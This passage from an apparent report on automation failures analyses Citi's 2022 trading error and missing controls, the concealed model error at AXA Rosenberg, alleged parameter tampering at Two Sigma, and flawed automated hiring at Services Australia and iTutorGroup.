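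PTE's hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value, but they were badly suited to this error because they applied only to individual orders. One stopped any order above $2 billion and the other any order above 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have totalled almost $698 billion without triggering the first block. The London desk had no block on the total value of a basket. The firm's Delta 1 desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order before it reached CitiSmart.

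A second block was also missing, and the regulators found that it would have stopped every order in the basket. When PTE sent orders directly to an exchange or broker, a hard block stopped any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume. The block did not apply to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. This may have been because an algorithm spreads an order out, but no algorithm can comfortably sell several days' worth of trading in one day.

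Another control in CitiSmart suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The firm set the limit at 5% in 2015, and its electronic execution desk raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA thought that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. This is plausible because the European index fell by just over 4% from its previous close, so many individual shares must have fallen by more than 5% and few by 15%.

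### Ten minutes to notice, three and a half to stop

CitiSmart began processing the orders at 08:56:40. The trader saw an unexpected exposure on a risk screen at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Recovery therefore took 13 minutes and 50 seconds. Detection took about 10 minutes and 20 seconds, or three-quarters of that time, and diagnosis and intervention together took the other three and a half minutes.

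Knight took perhaps five minutes to detect its problem and 40 to search for the cause, the reverse of the proportions at Citi. Diagnosis was quick at Citi because the person who noticed the problem had also entered the order. The trader expected the client's trade to add $1.075 billion of exposure on the risk screen, but the screen showed a short position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing fast. The trader went back to PTE and found the mistake. Knight's staff had to start from a mixed account full of positions that nobody recognised.

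Luck played a large part in the timing. According to the PRA, the trader had opened the risk screen to check that a junior colleague had correctly booked a placeholder for the client's trade. If that check had come ten minutes later, the algorithm might well have kept selling for ten more minutes, because neither monitoring team was close to finding the cause.

At 09:07 the risk screen showed a short position of $800 million. The client's trade could only have made that position look smaller, which suggests that the algorithm had already sold at least that much, more than half of the final total. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute on average, so if a trader meant to sell $58 million, an alarm on the amount sold could have gone off within about a minute of the start. Even with the same slow cancellation, selling would then have stopped in under five minutes.

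The trader also needed several attempts to cancel the trade after noticing the error, which should not have been necessary. Neither regulator explains why the first attempts failed. At the average rate of loss, about $3.5 million a minute, the three and a half minutes between noticing the error and stopping the trade cost some $12 million.

Outsiders could see the effect long before the trader did. The STOXX 600, an index of shares from across Europe, fell by more than another two percentage points in about two minutes from 08:58, according to FX Empire's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading*. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes. The British holiday had left European markets with about a quarter less liquidity than usual, so each sale moved prices further.

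The two British regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall. According to Banking Dive, Germany's regulator went further and said that control failures at a Citi subsidiary led to the crash. The timing makes it hard to doubt that the sales set off the crash, but they may not explain its full size. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was the other algorithms and automatic sell orders that the first fall triggered. This would help explain how a $1.4 billion sale briefly wiped some €300 billion off share values, though in a thin market a modest sale can lower the price at which all of a company's shares are valued.

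Prices recovered most of the fall that day, but the trades stood. *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, found no fault in its own systems and saw no reason to cancel the trades. Citi said that evening that it had identified the error within minutes and "corrected it". It had stopped the selling in that time, but it could not undo the sales, and anyone else who had sold at the bottom also kept the loss.

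### Why two monitoring teams did not help

Citi's algorithmic service desk normally watched orders from the firm's own traders. It was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year despite the firm's efforts to fill it. Because of scheduled leave, it handed its duties to the electronic execution desk at 08:48 that morning, eight minutes before the basket reached the market. That desk usually looked after orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of orders from internal desks.

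Within six seconds of 08:56:40, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order. Each alert was for an order worth more than $25 million, and a viewer could see on the screen that all the orders came from a single desk and trader. The alerts did not stop the orders, so they were useful only if somebody acted on them. The covering desk did not pass them on or report the large number of suspensions that followed.

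When the market fell, clients called this desk to ask why, and its staff phoned other trading desks in the firm and searched the newswires for a cause. They did not at first connect the fall with a Citi order, although the evidence was on a screen they were responsible for. The failure had created urgent work that distracted them from its source. They learned of the firm's role from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

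If someone had phoned the trader at 08:59, selling would have ended at about 09:02:30, eight minutes sooner, assuming it still took three and a half minutes to cancel the orders. The caller would have had a little over two minutes beforehand to notice that 284 large orders had one origin. They could then have simply asked, "Did you mean to sell this much?", without understanding the algorithm.

The second team was supposed to watch independently for signs of a disorderly market. It used a separate system that took in selected alerts from the trading systems and filtered them. On 2 May the filter passed only eight alerts. In their notices, both regulators describe these in one place as alerts about large orders and in another as alerts about suspensions caused by a limit on the rate of messages. The figures fit the second description, in which the filter removed 226 of 234 alerts. Under either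 description, the team saw only a small part of the basket's value.

Filtering excess alerts is sensible, and the team would have had little use for 234 in a row, but a filter that drops most of a burst also hides the burst. A better design would have grouped the alerts into a single line showing their number, total value and common source, much the same fix that the trader's warning box needed.

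The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no answer and followed up four hours later. Even if the filter had let everything through, the slow response might have wasted much of the benefit, because emailing a busy desk is a poor way to report an error that is costing millions of dollars a minute.

Neither team shortened the recovery. The firm nominally had two independent safeguards, but one depended on a desk that had other work to do, and the other depended on a message to that same desk.

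### The warnings before 2022

The firm had seen most of these weaknesses before. In May 2018 a client wanted to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares in one company simultaneously. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The electronic execution desk saw the rejected purchase but not the rejected sale, and it resubmitted a purchase order for 2 million shares without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The desk's monitoring system did not link related orders or rank alerts by value, so staff worked through them one after another. The firm concluded that it needed to rank alerts by value. Four years later, the same desk was covering for its colleagues when the 284 alerts arrived.

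A third earlier incident, in May 2021, occurred after several checks in the firm's order router had been off for four months without anyone noticing. That January the firm had switched off one check because another system already performed it, and a software bug switched off several others, including one against duplicate orders. In May the router began to send an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and staff had stopped the router by 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that many orders take about half an hour, so the exchange needed roughly 12 minutes to notice and the firm another 18 to respond. Citi's monitors had received no alert because the control that would have produced it was off.

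Internal auditors had also found problems directly relevant to the events of 2022. In June 2018 they attributed some of the Delta 1 business's problems to "over reliance on partially mitigating controls". In August 2020 they reported that managers in the firm's European share-trading business did not monitor whether traders were right to override soft blocks in PTE and another system. Without such monitoring, the firm could not tell whether its warnings were too frequent to be useful or traders were ignoring good ones. In a further audit of Delta 1 in November 2020, they tested 31 controls and judged 61% effective. Only eight of the 31 were meant to prevent errors, and the rest to detect them afterwards. Twenty-eight relied on manual work.

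The PRA had repeatedly raised trading controls with the firm. In August 2020 it wrote to regulated firms about the importance of automatic preventive controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. The firm assessed itself against the letter in March 2021, found weaknesses under all 11 headings and drew up 59 remedial actions. In January 2022, three months before the incident, the PRA told the firm that its assessment still did not address some points about preventive controls.

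Citi reported regularly to the PRA, hired an outside consultant to check its work, and fixed most of the problems its auditors had identified. The PRA complained that it did not fix everything completely or quickly enough. The delay is hard to excuse because Citi already had the control it needed, the basket limit in New York, and did not have to invent a new one or wait for a long programme of reforms.

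### Relying on the next control

The original error was human, and the algorithm carried out its instructions properly. The case is an odd example of over-reliance on automation, particularly since the trader overrode hundreds of automatic warnings. Within about two minutes, the trader trusted the system's value field too much and its warnings too little, so a general instruction to be more sceptical of the system would have helped little.

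Over-reliance is easier to see in how the firm arranged its controls. The soft blocks were useful only if traders read them, the alerts only if a desk acted on them, and the 15% price limit only if somebody kept it up to date. Each control could look adequate as long as others backed it up, but the firm does not appear to have asked how likely they were to fail together.

Whether checks fail independently makes a large difference. Suppose that each of two checks misses one error in 100. If they fail independently, one error in 10,000 gets past both. But if both fail only when market data is missing, which happens on one day in 100, then one error in 100 gets past both, and the second check adds nothing. On 2 May, missing data turned the value field into a false confirmation and removed the figure from the basket warning. Similarly, the holiday thinned the market while the usual monitors were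 on leave.

Citi changed its limits within eleven days of the incident. On 5 May it cut the hard block on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It returned the price limit to 5% on 5 or 6 May, depending on the regulator's account. On 13 May it extended the 95% limit on daily volume to orders bound for CitiSmart's algorithms and gave the London desk a $4 billion hard block on baskets. London had gone nine years without the basket limit used in New York.

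A $4 billion limit is well suited to catching this particular error, even though it is far above the $58 million a trader wants to sell. With the index at 7,684, typing any dollar amount above about $520,000 into the quantity box would exceed the limit. A smaller error could still get through. If a trader multiplied a $58 million basket by 50, the total would be $2.9 billion, and only the other limits could stop it. The algorithm would at least sell it slowly, at about $90 million in fourteen minutes if it spread the order evenly over the same trading hours.

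The German regulator, BaFin, also fined Citi's Frankfurt company €12.975 million for lacking effective limits on its trading systems (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). After the crash, the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, turned its attention to such controls and launched a review of them at firms across the bloc (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. Citi was therefore probably not the only firm with weak controls.

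In July 2022 the PRA ordered an independent expert review of the firm's share-trading controls. The reviewer thought the changes to the limits were a sound response and that senior staff had become involved promptly once they knew of the incident. But the firm had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed a trade from entry to exchange to see, for instance, what CitiSmart would do with a basket after a trader had overridden the warnings in PTE. Such a test with the price feed switched off would probably have exposed both the field that read −58,000,000 and the basket warning with no value in it.

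## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: faults in investment models that lasted for years

Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes on plainly abnormal orders, but a faulty investment model may never produce one. Its portfolios look normal, its trades go through properly, and the only symptom may be slightly lower returns than clients hoped for. At AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, such a fault lasted from April 2007 until the autumn of 2009. At Two Sigma, a quantitative investment firm in New York, staff knew by 2019 that its models' settings were poorly protected. An employee allegedly began to exploit this weakness in late 2021, and the firm did not deal with it until August 2023.

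### Decimals and percentages

AXA Rosenberg's model chose investments "largely without human interaction", according to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). The firm settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The model had three parts. The Alpha Model evaluated companies on their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risks specific to each company and the "common factor" risks that many companies share, such as those of an industry or a country. The Optimizer balanced the results of the other two parts and recommended a portfolio for each client.

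In April 2007 the firm's research centre introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model sent their results as decimals and others as percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before combining them. An error in the code prevented this conversion. The SEC found that the error effectively eliminated common factor risks from the model's decisions.

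An invented example shows how much damage a missing conversion can do. Take a portfolio of 100 oil companies in equal amounts, each with a specific risk of 30% a year and a shared industry risk of 20%. The specific risks largely cancel out, leaving 30/√100 = 3%, but the industry risk does not. The portfolio's true risk is

√(3² + 20²) ≈ 20.2%.

If the industry risk arrives as 0.2 and the Optimizer reads it as 0.2%, the result is

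√(3² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.0%.

A portfolio made up entirely of oil companies now looks very safe. This fits the complaint from AXA Rosenberg's clients that their portfolios were overexposed to certain industries.

The research centre had tested the new Risk Model and run simulations with it, but the simulations missed the error, and nobody independent had checked the code that joined the model to the Optimizer. The error went undetected for about 26 months, until June 2009, when an employee working on the next version of the Risk Model compared it with the existing one and got results he did not expect. Diagnosing the error then took a few weeks at most.

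### Silence from June to April

In late June the employee presented the error to a small group that included Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, and argued for fixing it immediately. Rosenberg said the correction should wait for the new Risk Model. He told everyone who knew of the error to keep quiet, and he said no when the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer. The first order calls him only a "Senior Official", but the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), issued against him that September, names him.

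Neither order establishes why Rosenberg wanted secrecy. Holding a correction until the next release can be reasonable, depending on how much harm the delay would do, because any change to a live model may introduce new errors. But Rosenberg did not ask for any analysis of the error's impact, and the risk of new errors was no reason to keep the problem from the chief investment officer. He owned or controlled 21% of the group and received large distributions from its fees, so he stood to lose money if clients left. The SEC records these facts without calling them his motive.

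His instruction was hard to defy because he had written the original model and colleagues regarded him as the research centre's intellectual leader. Only he and an informal "micro group" of trusted employees had full access to the code, and none of them was responsible for compliance.

Since at least the beginning of 2009, a second team, based in London and reporting to the chief investment officer, had been testing the model to find the cause of the clients' complaints. Its members discussed their findings with the employee who had discovered the error and had been ordered not to mention it. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research centre's staff admitted that it existed. On 24 September the investment committee approved a correction for portfolios managed in the United States, although some of its members did not know that they were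 correcting an error. The other portfolios were not corrected until late October or early November.

In the meantime, the firm kept giving clients wrong answers. In July it blamed market volatility for one client's poor results, and in August it told another that the common factor controls were working. When a director asked about the model's performance in early October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it.

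An employee finally told the chief executive in late November. The firm opened an internal investigation a month later and finished it in mid-March 2010. It disclosed the error to the SEC only on 31 March, at the end of the first day of an on-site examination that the agency's staff had announced beforehand. It told clients on 15 April, nearly ten months after the discovery. In its letter to them, the firm conceded that staff had not reported the matter in a "complete and timely manner", according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*.

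The firm's escalation policy already required staff to tell senior management of any breakdown in risk controls that caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. The eventual loss was more than 8,000 times the first figure. But the policy relied on the people who knew about a breakdown to report it, and the chairman had told them to say nothing. The settlement dealt with this problem more directly by requiring a way for employees to report breaches anonymously to a compliance committee.

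### What the error cost

The SEC put clients' losses at $216,806,864, across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios. This is an estimate, because nobody can observe what a correct model would have earned. The consultancy Cornerstone Research estimated how much extra exposure to common factors the error might have given each portfolio each month. It then calculated the effect of that exposure on the month's return, applied that effect to the money invested and assumed that the difference would have been reinvested.

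AXA Rosenberg compensated clients in full and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. According to the SEC (2012), these were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. The SEC also credited a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error.

Most of the loss probably built up before anybody knew of the error. If it built up evenly, 10 to 14% of it, or roughly $22 million to $30 million, came in the three or four months between discovery and correction. The true share could be quite different, because the harm depended on how the overweighted industries performed and the period included the 2008 crash. The SEC's case was mainly about the concealment, but better testing in 2007 would have saved clients far more than promptly disclosing the error in 2009.

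### Two Sigma's unprotected settings

By contrast, people at Two Sigma recognised the weakness before anyone allegedly exploited it.

Changing a forecasting model's parameters, the numbers that control how it turns data into predictions, can alter its behaviour as much as rewriting its code. Two Sigma stored these parameters where modellers could change them after a model had been approved, without seeking approval again. In an order of January 2025, the SEC found that employees had recognised the vulnerability by March 2019 and that the firm did not address it until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

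The employee at the centre of the case was Jian Wu, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The agency alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly changed at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create. The changes allegedly made the models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he told the firm that their forecasts were unique.

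When one model copies another's good forecast, the firm bets more on that forecast than it intended. Suppose a firm averages ten models, giving each a tenth of the influence. If one model starts to copy another, the copied forecast has a fifth of the influence. The copy also looks successful when judged by its own results, because it does as well as the original. According to the SEC, Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its strategies.

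The changes cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Other funds did better than they otherwise would have, reportedly by more than $400 million, so anyone watching only the firm's combined profit would have seen an improvement.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York has also brought criminal charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, it alleges that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that he received about $23 million in inflated pay. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm dismissed him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and the allegations remain unproven.

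If the dates are right, Two Sigma had at least 32 months to restrict access before the first alleged change, and then took another 21 to do so. Restricting access at any time in those first 32 months would have prevented such changes before clients lost any money. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was also looking into a rift in the firm's hierarchy that had left it unable to make basic management decisions. The rift may help explain the delay, but it is a poor excuse, because a firm should be able to restrict who can edit a live model even while its leaders are feuding.

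### How long returns can hide a fault

Investors might expect poor results to expose a faulty model sooner or later. The trouble is how much later. Suppose that a fault costs d a year and that a portfolio's return varies around its benchmark with a standard deviation of σ a year. After n years, the average yearly return has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of σ/√n. The fault stands out at two standard errors when

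d = 2σ/√n, or n = (2σ/d)².

With d = 2% and σ = 4%, that takes 16 years. A fault of 1% a year would take 64.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the fault costs the same every year, σ does not change, returns in different periods are independent, and somebody knows what the portfolio would have earned without the fault. The chance of detecting the fault after 16 years is also only about 50%, because random variation will push the measured shortfall below two standard errors about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 32 years of data.

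Looking at returns more often does not reduce the number of years required, because daily figures supply more observations but each has proportionately more noise. Correlation between periods can increase that number. In a simple model where each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, it rises from 16 years to 24. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) provides tables showing how the minimum significant Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility) depends on the length of the record and on such correlation.

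The weakest assumption is that the baseline is known. If the firm had to estimate its normal return from 16 clean years before the fault, that estimate would have a standard error of 1%, which is the most total error that would still put a 2% fault at two standard errors. Later data would add its own error, so no amount of it would be enough to reach that threshold.

A firm can do better by monitoring continuously instead of waiting for a fixed date. A cumulative-sum chart adds up shortfalls against the expected return, after an allowance for chance, and starts again from zero whenever the total turns favourable. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains the difficulty in choosing that threshold: avoiding false alarms too strenuously causes a long delay in detecting a real change. In the standard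 model of continuous returns, with a threshold h, the average times are

- until a false alarm: (2σ²/d²)(eʰ − h − 1)
- until a real fault triggers the alarm: (2σ²/d²)(h − 1 + e⁻ʰ).

For the same 2% fault, a chart that gives one false alarm in 20 years takes about six and a half years to detect it. If the firm tolerates only one false alarm in 100 years, detection takes nearly 15 years. A firm that used the first setting for each of 50 strategies would investigate two or three false alarms a year.

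Many managers watch drawdowns (falls from a previous peak) instead. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculate how far a long or deep drawdown should lower a manager's estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio. They point out that healthy strategies have unlucky streaks too. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) gives a chart of warning levels that, in its benchmark model, a sound strategy would exceed one time in ten. Among 20 independent sound strategies, about two would exceed their warning levels by luck alone. Even when a drawdown is abnormally deep, managers cannot tell from it alone whether the cause is a programming error, a strategy that has stopped working or an unusual market. In 2009, AXA Rosenberg's clients had good reason to find "market volatility" a believable explanation.

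Neither firm's fault consistently lowered returns. Ignoring industry risk could help a portfolio when its favoured industries rose, and the changes at Two Sigma benefited some funds while harming others. The average effect of such a fault on returns may be close to zero or even positive, in which case a test for underperformance would never find it. Employers have even less evidence to work with, because they get no performance data on the applicants their hiring systems reject.

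### Checks on code, settings and access

Because returns are noisy, faults in a model are easier to find by checking its code, settings and holdings directly. Someone at AXA Rosenberg could have given the Optimizer a test portfolio made up only of oil companies and compared its risk figure with one calculated by hand. An even easier test was to double every industry risk in the input. If the recommended portfolio hardly changed, the Optimizer was ignoring those risks. Either test would have taken an afternoon at most and needed no market data from after the launch.

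The clients' complaints about industry exposure were also better evidence than their complaints about performance. A portfolio's holdings show its exposure on any day, so the firm could have compared actual with intended exposure every month. It could also have compared actual with predicted volatility, which is much easier to measure than average return. Under the usual assumptions, sixty trading days give an estimate of volatility with a standard error of about 9% of its value. A portfolio several times as volatile as the Optimizer predicts should therefore be noticeable within a few months.

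These tests would not necessarily have caught the changes at Two Sigma, because the firm had approved the models in a different form. A program could detect such changes within a day by comparing checksums of the live and approved settings every night, provided the modeller could not edit the approved copy. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever the underlying file does. The firm could also have measured how closely each model's forecasts matched those of the others after release, which should have revealed that fourteen supposedly original models had begun to follow existing ones.

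Requiring a second person to approve modellers' proposed settings before they take effect would be better still. Secret tampering would then require an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The nightly comparison would not have caught the mistake at AXA Rosenberg, because it was in both the approved code and the running code.

### Over-reliance, concealment and weak management

For the first 26 months, the problem at AXA Rosenberg was mostly over-reliance. The firm let a model direct clients' money without independently checking the code that connected its parts. This resembles automation complacency, though the people responsible for testing were more at fault than anyone monitoring the model. The firm had also told clients that its internal controls covered the research centre, but some of them, including the internal audit programme, did not operate there. This weak management allowed the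 over-reliance to continue.

From late June 2009 the problem was concealment. Someone had already detected the error, understood it and proposed a fix, so more vigilance would not have helped. Waiting three to four months to make the corrections lengthened the recovery, and for months afterwards clients could not seek compensation because they did not know about the error. Rosenberg was not responsible for all of that later delay. The chief executive knew from late November, but the firm took another four and a half months to tell clients. Some investigation was reasonable, but the firm could have given clients a preliminary warning while it worked out the losses.

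Over-reliance explains less at Two Sigma. Staff knew the settings were unprotected, but the firm failed to act on that warning for 32 months. From November 2021, if the allegations are true, one employee hid what the models were doing from the firm. Management's failure continued during that time, because the open access that allowed the first change also allowed all the others. The firm did rely too much on its original approvals, which covered models that had since been changed. But setting a deadline for the repair its own staff had already identified would have been enough to prevent the harm, even without suspicion of Wu or better forecasts.

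## Services Australia, iTutorGroup and Amazon: how hiring errors came to light

An employer learns how its hires perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the people who were selected.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and 300 of them would do the work well. A filter rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history, which has nothing to do with the job, and this removes half of the good applicants. The recruiter still has 150 good applicants to choose from. If she interviews competently, the new staff will be as good as they would have been without the filter, and the company's records won't show that it wrongly rejected 150 people. Most of them would not have been hired anyway, since there were only 50 jobs, but they lost a fair chance at one.

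The filter would cause a noticeable problem only if good applicants were scarce. With 200 jobs to fill, the recruiter would run short, but she would probably blame the labour market. The fault comes to light only if somebody checks the rejected applications or a rejected applicant objects. Applicants have little basis for objecting, because they usually see only their own application and a standard rejection.

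### 18,000 applications and no selection panel

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's welfare payments and public health insurance, employs more than 34,000 people and often recruits in bulk. In December 2020 it advertised jobs at two middle grades of the Australian Public Service (APS), APS 5 and APS 6, and received about 18,000 applications. To recruit faster and save staff time, it had a recruitment company run the whole selection online. The fullest account is the *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) of the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions in the APS.

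Applicants completed a series of online assessments, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. The process used automated and AI-assisted techniques, though the Commissioner does not specify which assessments used which techniques. Each assessment had a pass mark, and anyone who fell short went no further. The rating on the last one determined whether an applicant entered a "merit pool" of suitable candidates, and which pool. No selection panel, whose members would normally have been the operators, sifted the applications or interviewed anyone.

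From August 2021 the agency used the pools to promote 747 existing public servants. Some colleagues who had missed out asked the Commissioner for a review, in which a committee of three independent members compares the person promoted with the applicants who requested it. The committee reads the recruitment records, references and any statements from the candidates, and may hold interviews. It then confirms the promotion or gives it to somebody else, and the agency must comply. Sixteen committees reviewed 115 of the 747 promotions and overturned 11.

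The committees overturned 11 of these 115 promotions, or 9.6%. They usually overturn about 1% of the promotions they review, and in all their other reviews that year they overturned one out of 154. At the usual rate, 115 reviews would produce about one reversal, and chance alone would hardly ever produce 11. However, the Commissioner does not report how the 11 were spread across the committees. If most came from one or two of them, unusually strict members could explain part of the excess.

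The size of the round is a poor explanation. In 2019–20 the Commissioner's office handled about three times as many reviews with ten or more parties as in 2021–22, but the share of promotions overturned stayed low.

### Why 11 of 115 is not an error rate

The 9.6% rate may not hold for all 747 promotions, because the committees examined only those that an unsuccessful applicant had challenged. People who were sure they were better than the winner presumably challenged more often, which would make the rate too high. But a committee compares the winner only with the people who applied for the review. If the strongest unsuccessful applicant did not apply for one, the committee would confirm a promotion that should have gone to that person, which would make the rate too low. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

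Even if the committees were right every time, the share of the 747 promotions that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.5% (11, if all 632 unreviewed promotions were sound) to 86% (643, if none of them was). The true share is surely far below 86%, but the reviews are not enough to estimate it without further assumptions.

Many of the 18,000 could not have asked for a review. An applicant had to be a permanent public servant at APS 5 or below, have applied for the same location as the successful candidate, and ask within 14 days of the official notice of the promotion. Someone from a private company who failed the first online test therefore had no right to a review, and neither did a public servant on a temporary contract. The successful candidate also had to be a permanent public servant, so nobody could use the scheme to challenge the appointment of an outsider.

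Few of the people entitled to apply for a review did so. Most review applications come from people who have won a promotion and apply as a precaution, in case a colleague challenges it. If only winners apply, the applications lapse. Across the public service in 2021–22, unsuccessful candidates made 116 of the 733 eligible review applications. Finding a problem in a recruitment round of 18,000 applications therefore depended on very few determined people.

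An overturned promotion also does not prove that the online process had rejected the better candidate. Everyone in a merit pool is treated as equally suitable, but a committee comparing two of them may well find one stronger. The Commissioner does not say how many of the 11 new winners were already in a pool and how many had failed an assessment. If they had failed, the process had rejected someone better than a person it accepted, which is a more serious fault than grading people within a pool too coarsely.

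### How far was automation to blame?

The Commissioner concluded that the selection process did not always identify the best candidates, but she did not find that any AI tool had assessed anyone wrongly. Her meetings with the agency covered the design of the whole process: the techniques used, how well they measured the qualities needed for the work, and how overall suitability was judged.

In a press release about its annual report, the Merit Protection Commissioner (2022) tied the overturned decisions more closely to AI and automation than the report did, and referred to newly designed selection "processes" in the plural. The report supports a narrower claim, because 11 of that year's 12 reversals came from a single round that introduced automated techniques, an outside contractor and selection without a panel all at once. The published figures don't make it possible to separate the effects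 of these changes.

Pass marks can produce bad results even when every test is marked correctly. Suppose that applicants need 60 on each of two early tests and 70 on the last, and that only the last result counts for entry to the pool. Someone who scores 95, 90 and 69 is rejected despite averaging 85, while someone who scores 61, 62 and 71 gets in with an average of 65. A human marker applying the same rules would get the same result. Each additional test also rejects some good applicants. If a good applicant has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, only 59% of good applicants pass all five.

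The committees also had more information than the online process, because candidates could put new evidence in their statements. Some reversals may therefore mean that the online process collected too little information, rather than that it scored the information badly.

Automation probably contributed by making it practical to do without a panel. Panels are slow and make mistakes too, but a panel member who read the applications could have asked why someone with an excellent record had failed a questionnaire.

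The first promotions came about eight months after the advertisement, so nobody could challenge a decision before then. Candidates had 14 days to apply for a review, and the target for completing a small review was eight weeks, so the first reversal was unlikely before October 2021, about ten months after the round opened. Applications for review surged in September and October, when the Commissioner's office had two people to process them, largely by hand. Services Australia paid for two more positions from January to June 2022. This was a sensible way to clear the backlog, though it is slightly awkward for an agency to fund the review of its own decisions.

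The agency later reviewed its recruitment and identified changes for future rounds. The Commissioner's report does not describe any reassessment of the applicants rejected in this round.

### Guidance, and the evidence to Parliament

The Commissioner also sponsored a project to advise other agencies. The project produced the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* (2022). Of 66 agencies surveyed that year, 15 had used such tools in the previous 12 months. Most agencies that had stopped using them said the main reason was that the tools did not work as intended.

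The guidance warns of automation bias among recruiters and recommends educating staff about the risks. That would have done little for the 2020 round, which had no panel to educate. The advice to avoid rejecting people on the result of a single AI-assisted assessment fits the case much better, as does the suggestion to run a new tool alongside the old method to check whether its results are reliable. A parallel run provides some of the missing feedback, because somebody assesses the people the tool would have rejected while there is still time to hire them.

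The rules have since become firmer. Under the Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026), AI tools must not make the final decision, and agencies are responsible for the tools their contractors use. The ban on final decisions offers little protection to applicants rejected at the first stage, because even a careful manager can approve the final list without learning who is missing from it. For shortlisting, the principles suggest a more useful safeguard, in which the selection panel reviews a random sample of applications to see whether it agrees with the tool. They ask for a "sufficiently robust" sample but don't specify a size.

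A rough number is easy to work out. If a tool wrongly rejects a share p of the people it turns down, a random sample of n rejected applicants contains at least one such person with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are wrong, the same chance takes a sample of about 300, which is still a small part of 18,000. At an hour per application, a sample of 60 would occupy a panel of three for a week and a half. The panel should judge the applications before it sees the tool's results, because otherwise it may just agree with the tool. The sample should also include some people who passed, or the panel may mistake ordinary disagreement between assessors for a software error.

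Rebecca Fawcett, deputy secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, later raised concerns about these tools at an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI in the public sector. According to CareerSpot, she cited reports that AI tools had wrongly assessed candidates and judged proven performers unsuitable. The union's surveys also found that 85% of respondents were uneasy about AI in hiring. This is weak evidence of error, because the reports are second-hand and unease is not a measure of accuracy.

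The remark about proven performers does suggest a good test, however. An agency could compare a tool's results with several years of appraisals, because it already knows how well staff who apply for promotion do their present jobs, including those it turns down. Appraisals have their own biases, and success at one grade does not guarantee success at the next. Still, if a tool fails a large share of an agency's best-rated staff, the agency has reason to investigate before it promotes anyone.

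### The birth date at iTutorGroup

The iTutorGroup case involved much simpler software. The three companies behind the brand taught English online to students in China and hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year. Tutors needed only a bachelor's degree to qualify, according to the law-firm summary by Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, but the application form also asked for a date of birth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, alleged that the companies had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC (2022) said in its announcement of the lawsuit that the companies had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in this way.

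One of these applicants, Wendy Pincus, exposed the alleged rule. She applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview, as HR Dive reports from the complaint.

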